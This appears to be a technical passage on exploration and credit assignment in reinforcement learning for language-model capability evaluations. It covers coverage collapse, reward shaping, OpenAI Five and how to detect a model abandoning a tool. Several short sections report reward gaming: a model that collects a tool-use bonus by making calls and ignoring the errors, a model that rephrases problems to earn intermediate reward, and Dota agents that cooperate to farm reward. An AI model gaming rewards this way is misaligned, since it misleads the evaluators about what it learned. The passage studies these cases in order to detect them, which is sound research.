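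*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that an evaluator with little time use the base model's pass@k on the test set as an indicator. Among the checkpoints it examined, those with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards.

### The chain problem

The chain from the previous section, with its reward only at the far end, is the standard example of a task where the starting rate is too low for training to work. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a version with H + 2 situations in a row and four actions in each, only one of which leads towards the reward. The policy stores the probability of each action directly.

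Their Proposition 4.1 puts a number on how fast the gradient shrinks. If the correct action is always less than 25% likely, the size of the gradient is at most

(1/3)^(H/4)

Meanwhile, the policy falls short by at least about an eighth of the largest possible total reward. For a chain of 600 steps, which is close to the shortest for which the proposition covers the gradient, the limit on the gradient's size is below 10⁻⁷¹. If the chain is long enough, the same limit applies to the second derivative and many higher ones, so an optimiser that uses curvature would also get almost no signal.

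These are exact gradients, calculated without sampling. An estimate from sampled rollouts would be exactly zero until one of them reached the end. Even an evaluator with unlimited rollouts would have trouble, because 10⁻⁷¹ is too small for the 32-bit numbers in which computers often store gradients.

R-max, an algorithm from 2002 that can solve the chain, records the result of each action in each situation. It treats any action it hasn't tried enough as if it would earn the maximum reward, which leads it to try those actions. On a chain of 20 steps, with four actions at each step that always have the same effect, R-max has only 80 combinations of situation and action to test. Choosing actions at random, with a one-in-four chance of being right at each step, would complete the chain without an error about once in a trillion attempts.

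*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) compares the main families of algorithms when every attempt must begin at the same starting point. The number of samples that R-max and similar methods need grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. For plain policy gradients, it grows exponentially with the length. The same is true of Q-learning if it explores only through occasional random moves, so learning off-policy doesn't solve the problem by itself. The paper's own algorithm keeps the policy gradient but saves a collection of earlier policies, which it uses to return to distant states and explore from there.

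R-max can't simply be applied to a language model. It depends on identifying when a situation recurs, and for a language model the situation is the whole text so far, which almost never recurs. Its guarantee of learning in time polynomial in the number of situations would also be of little use, since the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

### The coverage coefficient

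Language models have an advantage over the walker on the chain, which is that pre-training has already made some actions much likelier than others. *Coverage* is how much probability the starting policy gives to successful rollouts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts *x* and responses *y*, of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

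Here π_ref is the starting model, and π* is the policy that scores best once a penalty for moving away from the starting model is subtracted. If π* gives some response a probability of 50% and the starting model gives it one in two million, the coefficient is at least a million. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting model to get a high reward by chance.

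Their main negative result is a lower bound on sampling. Consider any algorithm that can use the model only by drawing responses from it, and that doesn't ask for the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. On the hardest problems in the class they study, the number of responses it has to draw is at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max / β)}

where R_max is the range of the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term is there because a strong penalty keeps π* close to the starting model, which limits how large the coefficient can get.

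The proof uses a problem with a single good response, to which the starting model gives very little probability. However cleverly an algorithm explores, it has only two ways to find that response. It can try different settings of the model's parameters, but almost all of them are useless, and the number to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Or it can sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov samples.

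Foster and colleagues show that exploration can reduce the amount of grading. Their algorithm draws many responses but asks for the reward only when a response differs enough from those already graded. The number of grades it needs grows at most logarithmically with the coverage coefficient, although the number of draws grows faster. This could help an evaluator who pays experts to grade laboratory protocols. If a program does the grading, sampling is probably the larger expense and the bound applies in full.

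A learner can need far fewer samples if it explores one step at a time. In the task with 20 choices at 50% each, the coefficient is about a million for whole responses but two for any single choice. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that can restart from the middle of a response can replace the whole-response coefficient with the single-choice one, under extra assumptions about what the model can represent.

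Restarting also lets an evaluator estimate a rare success rate with fewer samples. The evaluator can place the model at several points along a correct solution, measure how often it takes the next step from each, and multiply the results. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a related method to measure switches as rare as one decision in 100,000, reading the probability of the hammer directly from the model. The product is only an estimate, since a model that reached the tenth step by itself may be in a different position from one placed there. It also leaves out solutions that take another route.

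### Losing good coverage during training

A good starting rate means that successes will appear early in training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep appearing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE, the simple update that PPO and GRPO build on, can make the best response exponentially rare even while the average reward rises. They call this *coverage collapse*.

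They measure coverage by averaging 1/π(best responses | x) over prompts, which is the expected number of draws needed to see a best response. Their theorem describes a task with one prompt where this number is at most 6 for the starting model, so you could solve it by drawing a few dozen responses and keeping the one with the highest score. But the number of steps REINFORCE needs to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there grows exponentially with 1/√ε. The result assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. Li and colleagues found their exponential delays in long tasks with many interacting situations, whereas this delay arises in a single choice.

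A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a prompt has one best response with a reward of 1, a runner-up with a reward of 0.95, and a huge number of poor responses with a reward of 0. The model initially gives the best response 20% of the time and the runner-up 40%. The average reward is 0.58, so the best response and the runner-up both have a positive advantage, and training raises both their logits. But the gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, or 0.084 for the best response and 0.148 for the runner-up. The runner-up's logit therefore rises faster, and the runner-up takes probability from the best response as well as from the poor ones.

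Let *u* be the logarithm of the best response's probability divided by the total for the poor responses, and *v* the same for the runner-up. With very small steps, the quantity

e^(−v) − 0.95e^(−u) − 0.05(u + v)

stays constant, which makes it possible to find the low point. The best response falls from one in five to about one in 49,000, while the average reward climbs to 0.95. With a step size of 1, training then needs nearly two million updates to recover. If the runner-up's reward were 0.90, the best response would fall only to 7.5%. The closer the second-best option is to the best, the deeper the collapse.

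Unlike the undervalued tool in the previous section, the best response here has a positive advantage throughout and loses ground anyway.

The example also shows how little reward may be at stake. Training stalls at 0.95 out of 1, which wouldn't mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model could do the task at all. The theorem guarantees only that the policy on the plateau is still more than ε short, with ε at most 1/64. If there is a single prompt and the grader only passes or fails each response, the chance of a best response is the pass rate, which can't fall while the average reward rises. Training on many problems is more worrying, because shared weights could let a model improve on the easy ones while it loses its occasional successes on the hard ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports a pattern of this kind on school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning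 raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 when it followed the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning, whereas it raised both when applied directly to the pre-trained model.

### Resetting the reference model

Many training recipes penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Huang and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the model too close to the reference model to reach a high reward, while one weak enough to allow a high reward has a noticeable effect only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

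Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but to replace the reference model with the current one at regular intervals. Each stage then makes a small improvement on the last. If training solved each stage perfectly, the new policy would be

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · e^(η · r(x, y))

where r(x, y) is the reward and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The factor e^(ηr) depends only on the reward, so a response doesn't gain more merely because it is common. In the example above, with η = 1, the best response would catch up with the runner-up after 14 resets and reach about 99% after 100. Its probability would never fall below the initial 20%.

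Real training solves each stage only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, for most prompts every policy during training produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model. For a version of PPO with resets, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially.

An ordinary training set-up may not have this protection. Some published recipes, including DeepSeek's, reset the reference, but others keep it fixed or leave out the penalty. Many take only one to four gradient steps per batch, fewer than the theory recommends for each stage. The guarantees for complete algorithms also assume that the model's internal features stay frozen and that it answers in a single turn. It is not yet known whether they extend to agents that act over many turns.

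### Why language models may escape the worst cases

All of these lower bounds depend on deliberately hard problems, and pre-trained language models may seldom meet similar ones. The chain result assumes that the correct action has a probability below one in four at every step. A model trained on millions of debugging sessions and mathematical proofs will often assign a sensible next step a probability of 90% or more. At 90% per step, it would complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time, so training can start at once. The chain also has only one route to the reward, whereas most programs have many correct repairs.

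There is good evidence that models can do more than their first answer suggests. Foster and colleagues proved that coverage is necessary and cite several studies in which pre-trained models already had it for the tasks researchers cared about. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this hidden knowledge. They drew 50 answers to each question and, without an outside grader, kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across a range of models and tasks, these answers were often better than the model's ordinary ones.

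Theory also supports optimism if the starting rate is reasonable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that if the base model gives a correct response with probability α, policy gradient can reduce the failure rate to ε with a number of graded attempts that grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε, which is close to the minimum for any method in the paper's setting. If α is 0.1% and ε is 1%, the sum is 1,100, and even a sizeable multiple of that is well within an ordinary budget. The paper also finds that going far beyond the base model may require exponentially many attempts, but an evaluator would reach that limit only if the model almost never succeeded to begin with.

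Training on one task can also make a behaviour more likely on another. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of trying something else after a failure. This can't happen in the chain problem, where each situation has its own separate probabilities. Counting successes on one task may therefore underestimate the chance that the model will learn the behaviour if the training set contains related tasks where the same habit is rewarded.

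The optimistic case is strong for skills that are common in the training text, such as ordinary programming and mathematics. It is weaker for many dangerous-capability evaluations, whose tasks can run to hundreds of steps and require things that people rarely write down in full. A model could be 99% reliable at routine commands but only 5% likely to take the one unusual step an attack depends on. Evaluators can find out whether a model is like this by sampling from it, but not from general arguments about pre-training.

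### The measurement that decides

The most useful number is the expected count of groups in which the behaviour appears and succeeds over the whole planned run. To estimate it, the evaluator first describes the behaviour so that a person or program can recognise it in a transcript, for example "builds a test harness before editing and then repairs the program". The untrained model then attempts the training problems with the same tools, time limit and sampling temperature (which controls how random its choices are) as in training.

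Suppose training will use 250 problems and 100,000 rollouts in groups of eight, so that each problem comes up 50 times. The evaluator draws 12 attempts at each problem, 3,000 in all, and finds six successful repairs that used a harness. If every problem had the same success rate of 0.2%, about 200 groups would be expected to contain at least one success. If two problems produced three successes each, the expected number would be about 90, because training would include only 100 groups on those problems and nearly all of them would contain a success. Either figure would be encouraging by the standard of the chest experiment. The second would leave more doubt about whether the habit would spread to the other 248 problems, and 12 attempts per problem is too few to be sure of the rates.

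If the evaluator finds no successes in 3,000 attempts, the model could still succeed up to about 100 times during training. Lowering that limit to 10, a level at which only one run in ten learned to use the hammer, would take 30,000 failures in a row, or nearly a third of the training budget. Measuring each step separately, starting from points along a known solution, would usually take less compute.

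If the count is in the hundreds, the worst-case chain describes the task poorly. If training still fails, the evaluator should look for undervaluation or a loss of coverage during the run. If the count is below about ten, the model will probably never learn the behaviour in training, and a low final score would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. In that case, it would be better to change the reward, the starting policy or the budget before the run.

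## Setting the reward: what delay does to the learning signal

Once a model succeeds some of the time, training still has to connect each success with the actions that produced it. This gets harder as the delay between an action and its reward grows. An evaluator can partly control this difficulty by choosing the episode length, the discount and the reward before the run.

### Episode length, discounting and shared credit

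Training never counts a payoff that arrives after the episode ends, and a step limit that suits a skilled model can still be too short for one that is learning. Suppose a skilled model needs 40 steps to build a harness and repair the program, and a model that is still learning needs 60. With a limit of 50, every attempt by the learning model ends without a reward, so it never gets the practice it needs to finish in 40. An evaluator can check what share of rollouts reach the limit, and can train with a higher limit than the final test will have.

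Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step between the action and the reward, so a distant payoff shrinks but doesn't disappear. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value at γ = 0.99 and 61% at γ = 0.999.

Discounting can change which action is best. Suppose quick edits take 100 steps and succeed 45% of the time, while the harness route takes 500 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. At γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 0.165 and 0.006, so even a perfect learner would choose the quick edits. The harness route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9983. If both routes took equally long, discounting would shrink both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

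Much language-model training doesn't discount rewards for delay. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but ignores when the reward arrived. An action at step 5 therefore gets the same advantage as one at step 500. For a model trained this way, delay matters mostly because the reward depends on later actions. If the model builds a harness at step 5 instead of step 500, the wait doesn't reduce the credit, but the model has 495 more steps in which it could fail to make good use of the harness.

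The harness gets full credit for the payoff, but so does every other action in the rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If one wrong command on turn 3 ruins such an attempt, GRPO penalises the dozens of sound turns that follow as heavily as the mistake.

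Methods that assign credit to individual steps often reintroduce discounting. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them calculate the return for each step by discounting backwards from the end. Tan and colleagues' method uses a factor of 0.95, so an action 49 steps before the reward is credited with only 8% of it. However, they add this discounted result to the undiscounted GRPO advantage. An evaluator who adopts a step-level method should check its discount against the length of the task.

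### How many rollouts reveal a small effect

With enough data, the blurring averages out. How much data that takes depends on how much difference the action makes. Suppose an early choice raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. With *n* rollouts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50/n + 0.55 × 0.45/n) ≈ 0.705/√n

The five-point difference equals two standard errors when *n* is about 800. Even then, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time by chance. Detecting the effect four times out of five would take nearly 1,600 rollouts of each kind.

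A model that rarely makes the helpful early choice needs more rollouts in total. Bringing the difference in success rate to two standard errors takes about 4,400 rollouts if the model makes that choice one time in ten, and about 40,000 if it does so one time in a hundred. If a final edit decides whether the success rate is 10% or 90%, a handful of rollouts will show the difference. Training therefore gets a clear signal about decisive late steps long before it gets one about helpful early steps.

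Policy gradient methods adjust the weights after every batch, whether or not the effect they are learning from is statistically significant. Over many batches, a small true effect accumulates while much of the noise cancels out. But the early choice in this example adds only 0.05 to the expected reward, while noise moves the reward of a single rollout by about 0.5 in either direction. Until the model has tried the choice hundreds of times, noise can easily make the choice rarer, which leaves training with fewer samples to correct the mistake.

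The restart test described earlier avoids this shortage because it produces equal numbers of both kinds of rollout, however rare the choice is. Zhang proves that the average difference between the two sets is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both start from the same state and continue under the same policy and grader. For an agent, that state includes files, running programs and network connections. Feeding the transcript to the model again restores none of these. Zhang also constructs a case in which the recorded text, actions and rewards fit equally well whether the action helps or harms, so reading more transcripts would not settle which it does.

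### Assigning credit with PPO, GRPO and step-level methods

PPO's basic unit of credit is the change in the critic's estimate, V(s), after an action, plus any reward *r* that arrives immediately:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose γ = 1 and an agent has an estimated 45% chance of completing a repair. It builds a working harness, which raises the estimate to 60%, then makes a careless edit, which lowers it to 20%. The agent then finds and fixes the mistake, and the repair passes, giving a reward of 1. The three changes are +0.15, −0.40 and +0.80. Their sum, 0.55, equals the final reward minus the initial estimate. The agent can thus get credit for the harness hundreds of steps before the reward arrives, and can be penalized for the careless edit even though the rollout succeeds.

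Since the estimates can be wrong, PPO usually gives an action some credit for later changes too, weighting a change *k* steps later by (γλ)^k. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a common setting, a change 100 steps later gets only 0.6% of full weight. An early action therefore gets proper credit only if the critic has already learned that it leads to a promising situation.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics learn this. They used two standard tasks for language-model agents, ALFWorld (a text game about household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product). From points partway through a task, they sampled several possible next actions, ran each one to the end several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking of the actions. The ranking was less accurate at points farther from the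 end, and close to chance in the most distant third. Accuracy also fluctuated during training. The critic was therefore least reliable for early actions, whose credit depends on it most.

GRPO avoids these errors because it has no critic, but its comparisons are coarse. Tan and colleagues point out that its baseline is the average reward from the start of the task, even for actions near the end. Suppose the group succeeds 25% of the time, and one rollout reaches a position from which the model nearly always wins. When that rollout succeeds, each remaining step gets an advantage of 0.75 before division by the standard deviation, even though success was already almost certain.

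Step-level methods aim for fairer comparisons within the rollouts. One of them, GiGPO, finds steps where different rollouts in a group show the same observation and compares the discounted rewards that followed. If several rollouts reach the same product page, for example, it can compare the buttons the agent clicked there. This works only if situations recur, as they often do in a household with a few rooms. Two rollouts of an eight-hour programming task would hardly ever show exactly the same screen.

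*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines whole-rollout and step-level credit. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 85.9% with whole-rollout credit alone, 84.6% with step-level credit alone, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Giving step-level credit more weight at steps where the model's response was relatively improbable raised the rate to 96.9%, but shuffling those weights among the steps lowered it to 88.5%. The main result comes from a single trained model, so part of the gain over the fixed mixture may be due to chance.

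### Hindsight and predicted success

Tan and colleagues use the model itself to judge which actions mattered. After a rollout, they put the successful outcome into the prompt and recalculate how likely the model is to take each action. An action's share of the reward rises or falls by up to 20%, depending on whether its score is above or below the rollout's average. They add this step-level credit to the GRPO advantage. The extra scoring takes about 8% of the training time.

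Liu and colleagues instead give the critic a second output that predicts the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Each action earns credit for changes in that probability, and the credit counts for less when the predictions have been unreliable. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and obtained the following success rates.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
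| GRPO with hindsight credit | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| PPO with predicted success | 97.4% | 83.8% |

The gains may be smaller than they look. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from an earlier study, while Huo and colleagues quote 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO with the same model. Differences in set-up could explain part of this, since some WebShop experiments stop the agent after 15 steps and others after 30. A comparison within Tan and colleagues' experiments is more convincing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, increasing the weight on hindsight credit from 0.2 to 1 raised the success rate from 79.7% to 87.0%.

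They also found that the hindsight scores were sometimes too low for early preparatory actions, such as walking to a room or opening a cupboard, even though success depended on them. Averaging each step's credit with that of the next step raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld to 96.9%. The problem could be worse for building a test harness, because the model that scores the actions is the same one that seldom builds harnesses, and it may score this work too low.

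None of these methods can assign credit if every rollout fails. Tan and colleagues multiply the hindsight score by the final reward, so a failed rollout gives zero. Liu and colleagues' predictor, trained only on failures, would learn to predict failure at every step, leaving no changes in its predictions to credit. The benchmarks provide little evidence about this case, because the 7-billion-parameter model already solved 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone. If all the tasks were equally hard, about 72% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one success at the start of training.

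Better credit assignment doesn't directly stop a model from abandoning an undervalued action, such as choosing the simulation tool, either. But it might help indirectly, by identifying which steps worked in the few rollouts where the model used the tool well. The model could then get better at using the tool before it stops choosing it.

### Outcome rewards and intermediate rewards

A model can learn from a failed rollout only if it is rewarded for something other than final success. An evaluator could reward a repair agent for each test that passes, or a network-intrusion agent for each machine it finds. These intermediate rewards arrive sooner and more often, so the agent can learn from fewer rollouts.

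Some of the clearest evidence comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In an experiment with the simpler one-against-one version (OpenAI, 2018), the usual agent earned rewards for kills and other signs of progress, while another earned them only for winning. The second agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training. It reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent.

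Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on a small scale with full teams. An agent that learned only from wins and losses could consistently beat a scripted opponent, but it needed far more experience than one with intermediate rewards. After watching its games, they judged that it played worse early in a game and had learned to coordinate fights closer to the end. This fits the earlier calculation, since opening moves have the weakest connection to the result.

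A model may learn to earn the intermediate reward instead of doing the task, like the model that began every answer by rephrasing the problem. In Dota 2, two opposing copies of an agent could both gain reward by cooperating in ways that brought neither closer to winning. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward from each agent's own. Mistakes in a reward can also go unnoticed. The version of the agent that beat amateur players had been trained with a bug that heavily penalized it for reaching level 25.

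A safer approach, called potential-based shaping, is to reward changes in a measure of progress. If Φ(s) measures how far the task has advanced, each step earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next situation. If γ = 1 and Φ is set to zero at the end of every rollout, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does in between, so it can't profit from undoing and repeating a step, and the best policy stays the same. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this idea, but they note that its guarantees don't apply to their version.

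Potential-based shaping has no effect on plain GRPO, however. The extra rewards add the same constant to the total reward of every rollout in a group, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can only affect training if the method assigns credit to individual steps.

Huo and colleagues limit the risk in another way, by scaling the existing return up or down according to phrases in the environment's replies. Their method treats "You open" as a sign of progress and "Nothing happens" as a sign of a wasted step. An agent that kept opening cupboards for no reason would gain nothing unless it also completed the task. But if a failed rollout has a return of zero, scaling leaves it at zero, so the method still can't reward useful steps in that rollout.

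Evaluators can use intermediate rewards in training and still base the final score on the outcome alone. A model that has learned only to earn the intermediate rewards will then score low, which understates its ability. If the final score also gives marks for progress, evaluators may not notice that the model has learned the wrong thing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) warns that the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress.

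### What OpenAI Five showed

OpenAI Five, the team version of the Dota 2 agent, is strong evidence that on-policy training can teach an agent to play for distant payoffs. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues trained the agent with PPO over ten months, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (roughly 7 × 10²² operations) for the weight updates alone. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games its opponents abandoned.

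Berner and colleagues describe the discount as a time horizon, which is the game time per step divided by 1 − γ. They raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 seconds during training. At 840 seconds, γ is about 0.99984, and a reward 500 steps away keeps 92% of its value. In a separate test, they continued training an agent that had been trained with a 180-second horizon, using different horizons. Longer horizons produced more wins, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller.

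The agent's style of play changed in the same direction. Early in training, it favoured large fights over accumulating resources for later. It won quickly if the fights went well but had no way to recover if they didn't. It later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. OpenAI had expected such long horizons to require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but concluded that existing algorithms could work with enough scale and a reasonable way of exploring.

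The agent received rewards throughout the game rather than waiting 45 minutes for one. Winning was worth 5 points, but destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6, and gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings brought smaller rewards. The long-horizon result therefore shows only that PPO could connect actions with rewards several minutes later when it also had plenty of other feedback in between.

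Self-play also kept the task at a suitable difficulty. The agent played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. When two identical copies play each other, one of them wins, so even an unskilled agent gets examples of success. An agent trying to break into a fixed network may fail every time and get no such examples.

The scale was also far larger than in most evaluations. The 2018 version played 180 years of games a day, or about two million games of average length. At that rate, it would have used up the 100,000 rollouts budgeted in the previous section's example in a little over an hour.

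Even at this scale, the agent struggled to learn some good actions. Scripts handled several decisions, including which items to buy, and the team gradually transferred others to the agent. Berner and colleagues report that the agent could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never discover the few situations in which it helped or learn strategies that depended on using it well. They had similar trouble with buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. At first the agent used buyback worse than the script had, and it began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused it. The team solved this by giving the agent control of buyback in a small share of games and slowly increasing that share. When the agent's skill dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

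The method used to train OpenAI Five could also produce a stronger agent. During the original ten months of training, the team changed the network and the game more than twenty times without starting again. They then trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the game, using about a fifth as much computation. After two months, the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the one that had defeated the world champions, and it was still improving when they stopped.

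## During training: signs that a useful behaviour is being abandoned

OpenAI Five sometimes stopped using actions it had only just gained. An average score can't show this kind of loss, and it usually rises when a model drops a tool it handles badly. To notice the loss, an evaluator has to record what the model does in each rollout as well as its score. The record has to start with the first update, because once a model has stopped using a tool, its rollouts contain no evidence about that tool.

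### What to record

The simplest measurement uses rewards that training already collects. For each group of eight rollouts, the evaluator records whether all eight failed, all eight passed or the results were mixed. Only mixed groups give the model anything to learn from. The share of groups with at least one pass also estimates pass@8 on the training problems.

These shares help explain a plateau. Suppose the success rate levels off at 45%. If the model had a 45% chance on every problem, only about 1% of groups would have identical rewards, and the model could still learn from the rest. If 95% of groups have identical rewards, the model almost always solves some problems and almost always fails the others, so more of the same training will probably change little.

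Tracking rarer successes requires a separate test on problems outside the training set, such as 64 attempts at each of 50 problems after every 50 updates. If the average success rate rises while pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts) falls, the model is losing its occasional successes on harder problems.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the model uses each tool or strategy, and how often it succeeds when it does. The main warning sign is that use falls while success given use rises. The simulation tool from the earlier example follows this pattern. If the model starts by choosing the tool 10% of the time and using it well in 10% of those attempts, exact gradients lead to these figures:

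| Tool use | Success when using the tool | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 36.9% |
| 1.5% | 18% | 39.7% |
| 0.9% | 27% | 39.9% |
| 0.7% | 40% | 40.0% |

Success with the tool has more than quadrupled and has just caught up with success from answering directly, so tool use is about to recover. This would be a bad time to stop, even though overall success makes the run look converged. If success with the tool had stayed at 9%, dropping the tool would have been reasonable.

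Real logs are harder to interpret. At 0.7% use, 1,000 rollouts contain about seven attempts with the tool, too few to distinguish 27% success from 40%. The model may also stop using the tool on hard problems first, which would raise the success rate when it does use the tool without any gain in skill. The evaluator can avoid both difficulties by giving each saved version of the model the same set of problems, with the tool call already begun, and keeping these attempts out of training. With 200 such attempts, the measured success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. The evaluator can also directly read the model's probability of starting a tool call, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did with the hammer.

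### A skill lost while scores improved

*Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documents a model dropping a skill in this way. The researchers gave a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters two new operations: zooming in on part of an image and selecting frames from a video. At first the model used them in 20% of its rollouts. It answered correctly 23% of the time with them and 50% of the time without. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 7,500 worked examples, most of which showed the operations in use.

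Standard reinforcement learning then reduced the share of rollouts with a visual operation from about 55% to zero in 240 updates. Su and colleagues say this happened because the model still made more mistakes when using the operations than when reasoning in text, and because it could answer many of the training questions without looking more closely.

Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution images, rose from 79.0% before reinforcement learning to 81.1% after it, and its scores on the three other benchmarks rose too. The recorded failure rate of the operations stayed low because the model hardly used them. An evaluator should divide failures by the number of uses, not rollouts.

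The fix was a bonus for using a visual operation, given only when fewer than 30% of the rollouts for a question did so. If one rollout in eight used an operation, that rollout received an extra 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) ≈ 0.09, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Use of the operations still fell for the first 50 updates and then stayed level for about 150, while reasoning in text continued to earn more reward. After about 200 updates, use began to climb, eventually reaching 80%. The final model scored 84.3% on V* and averaged 2.5 percentage points more across the four benchmarks than the model trained without the bonus. That is a modest loss for an evaluator to miss, though it could be larger on tasks that require the tool.

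High use can also be misleading. In another run, the researchers fine-tuned the model without examples of recovering from mistakes. The model then called the operations more often, but a growing share of the calls failed. It had learned to collect the bonus by making a call, ignoring the error message and answering from the text. Success given use could still be high in such a run. An evaluator can test whether the tool contributes anything by replacing its output with a blank and checking if accuracy falls.

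Evaluators sometimes penalise a model for each tool call to save computing time. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

### Self-correction that turns into a single attempt

The visual operations received less reward than text at first, but a behaviour can also disappear when it receives just as much reward as the alternative. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to review its answer to a mathematics problem and correct it on a second attempt, without being told whether the first was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

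Standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the model's first and second attempts but didn't widen the gap between them. The model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged in most cases. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct itself or by learning to give the best possible first answer and repeat it. Only self-correction helps with new problems, but the training reward doesn't favour it.

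The paper's fix, called SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model can improve only by making corrections. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first, which raises the reward for correcting a wrong answer and lowers it for spoiling a right one. The resulting model scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6. Training on single attempts reached 61.8%, so an evaluator relying on that result would have understated the model's best score by 2.6 points.

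When a model is trained to correct its own answers, the evaluator should record how often the second answer differs from the first, and count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. SCoRe moved the difference in accuracy between the first and second attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4, mostly because the model spoiled fewer correct answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

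### Repetition and falling entropy

Training can also narrow a model's behaviour as a whole. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a choice between two gambles, two grid puzzles and the WebShop task. In the gambling task, the models reasoned in varied ways at first but later repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the *echo trap*. Training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that has earned some reward, so the model produces it more often, and the next round of training draws on less varied reasoning.

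The standard deviation of rewards within a group often fell before performance did. In the grid puzzle FrozenLake, with PPO, it dropped sharply at update 40, and the average reward collapsed at update 90. In the pushing puzzle Sokoban, both fell at around update 10, so there was no warning. The size of the gradient spiked later, at updates 90 to 170 depending on the task, and models rarely recovered. An evaluator should save the model often enough to return to a version from before the spike.

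The researchers' main fix was to train only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the 75% of prompts with the most variation extended stable training from 100 updates to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. The researchers also removed the KL penalty and raised the limit on how much one update can increase an action's probability.

The usual measure of variety is *entropy*. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Reinforcing successful tokens concentrates the probabilities, so entropy tends to fall. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates as it stopped exploring, and advises recording entropy from the first update.

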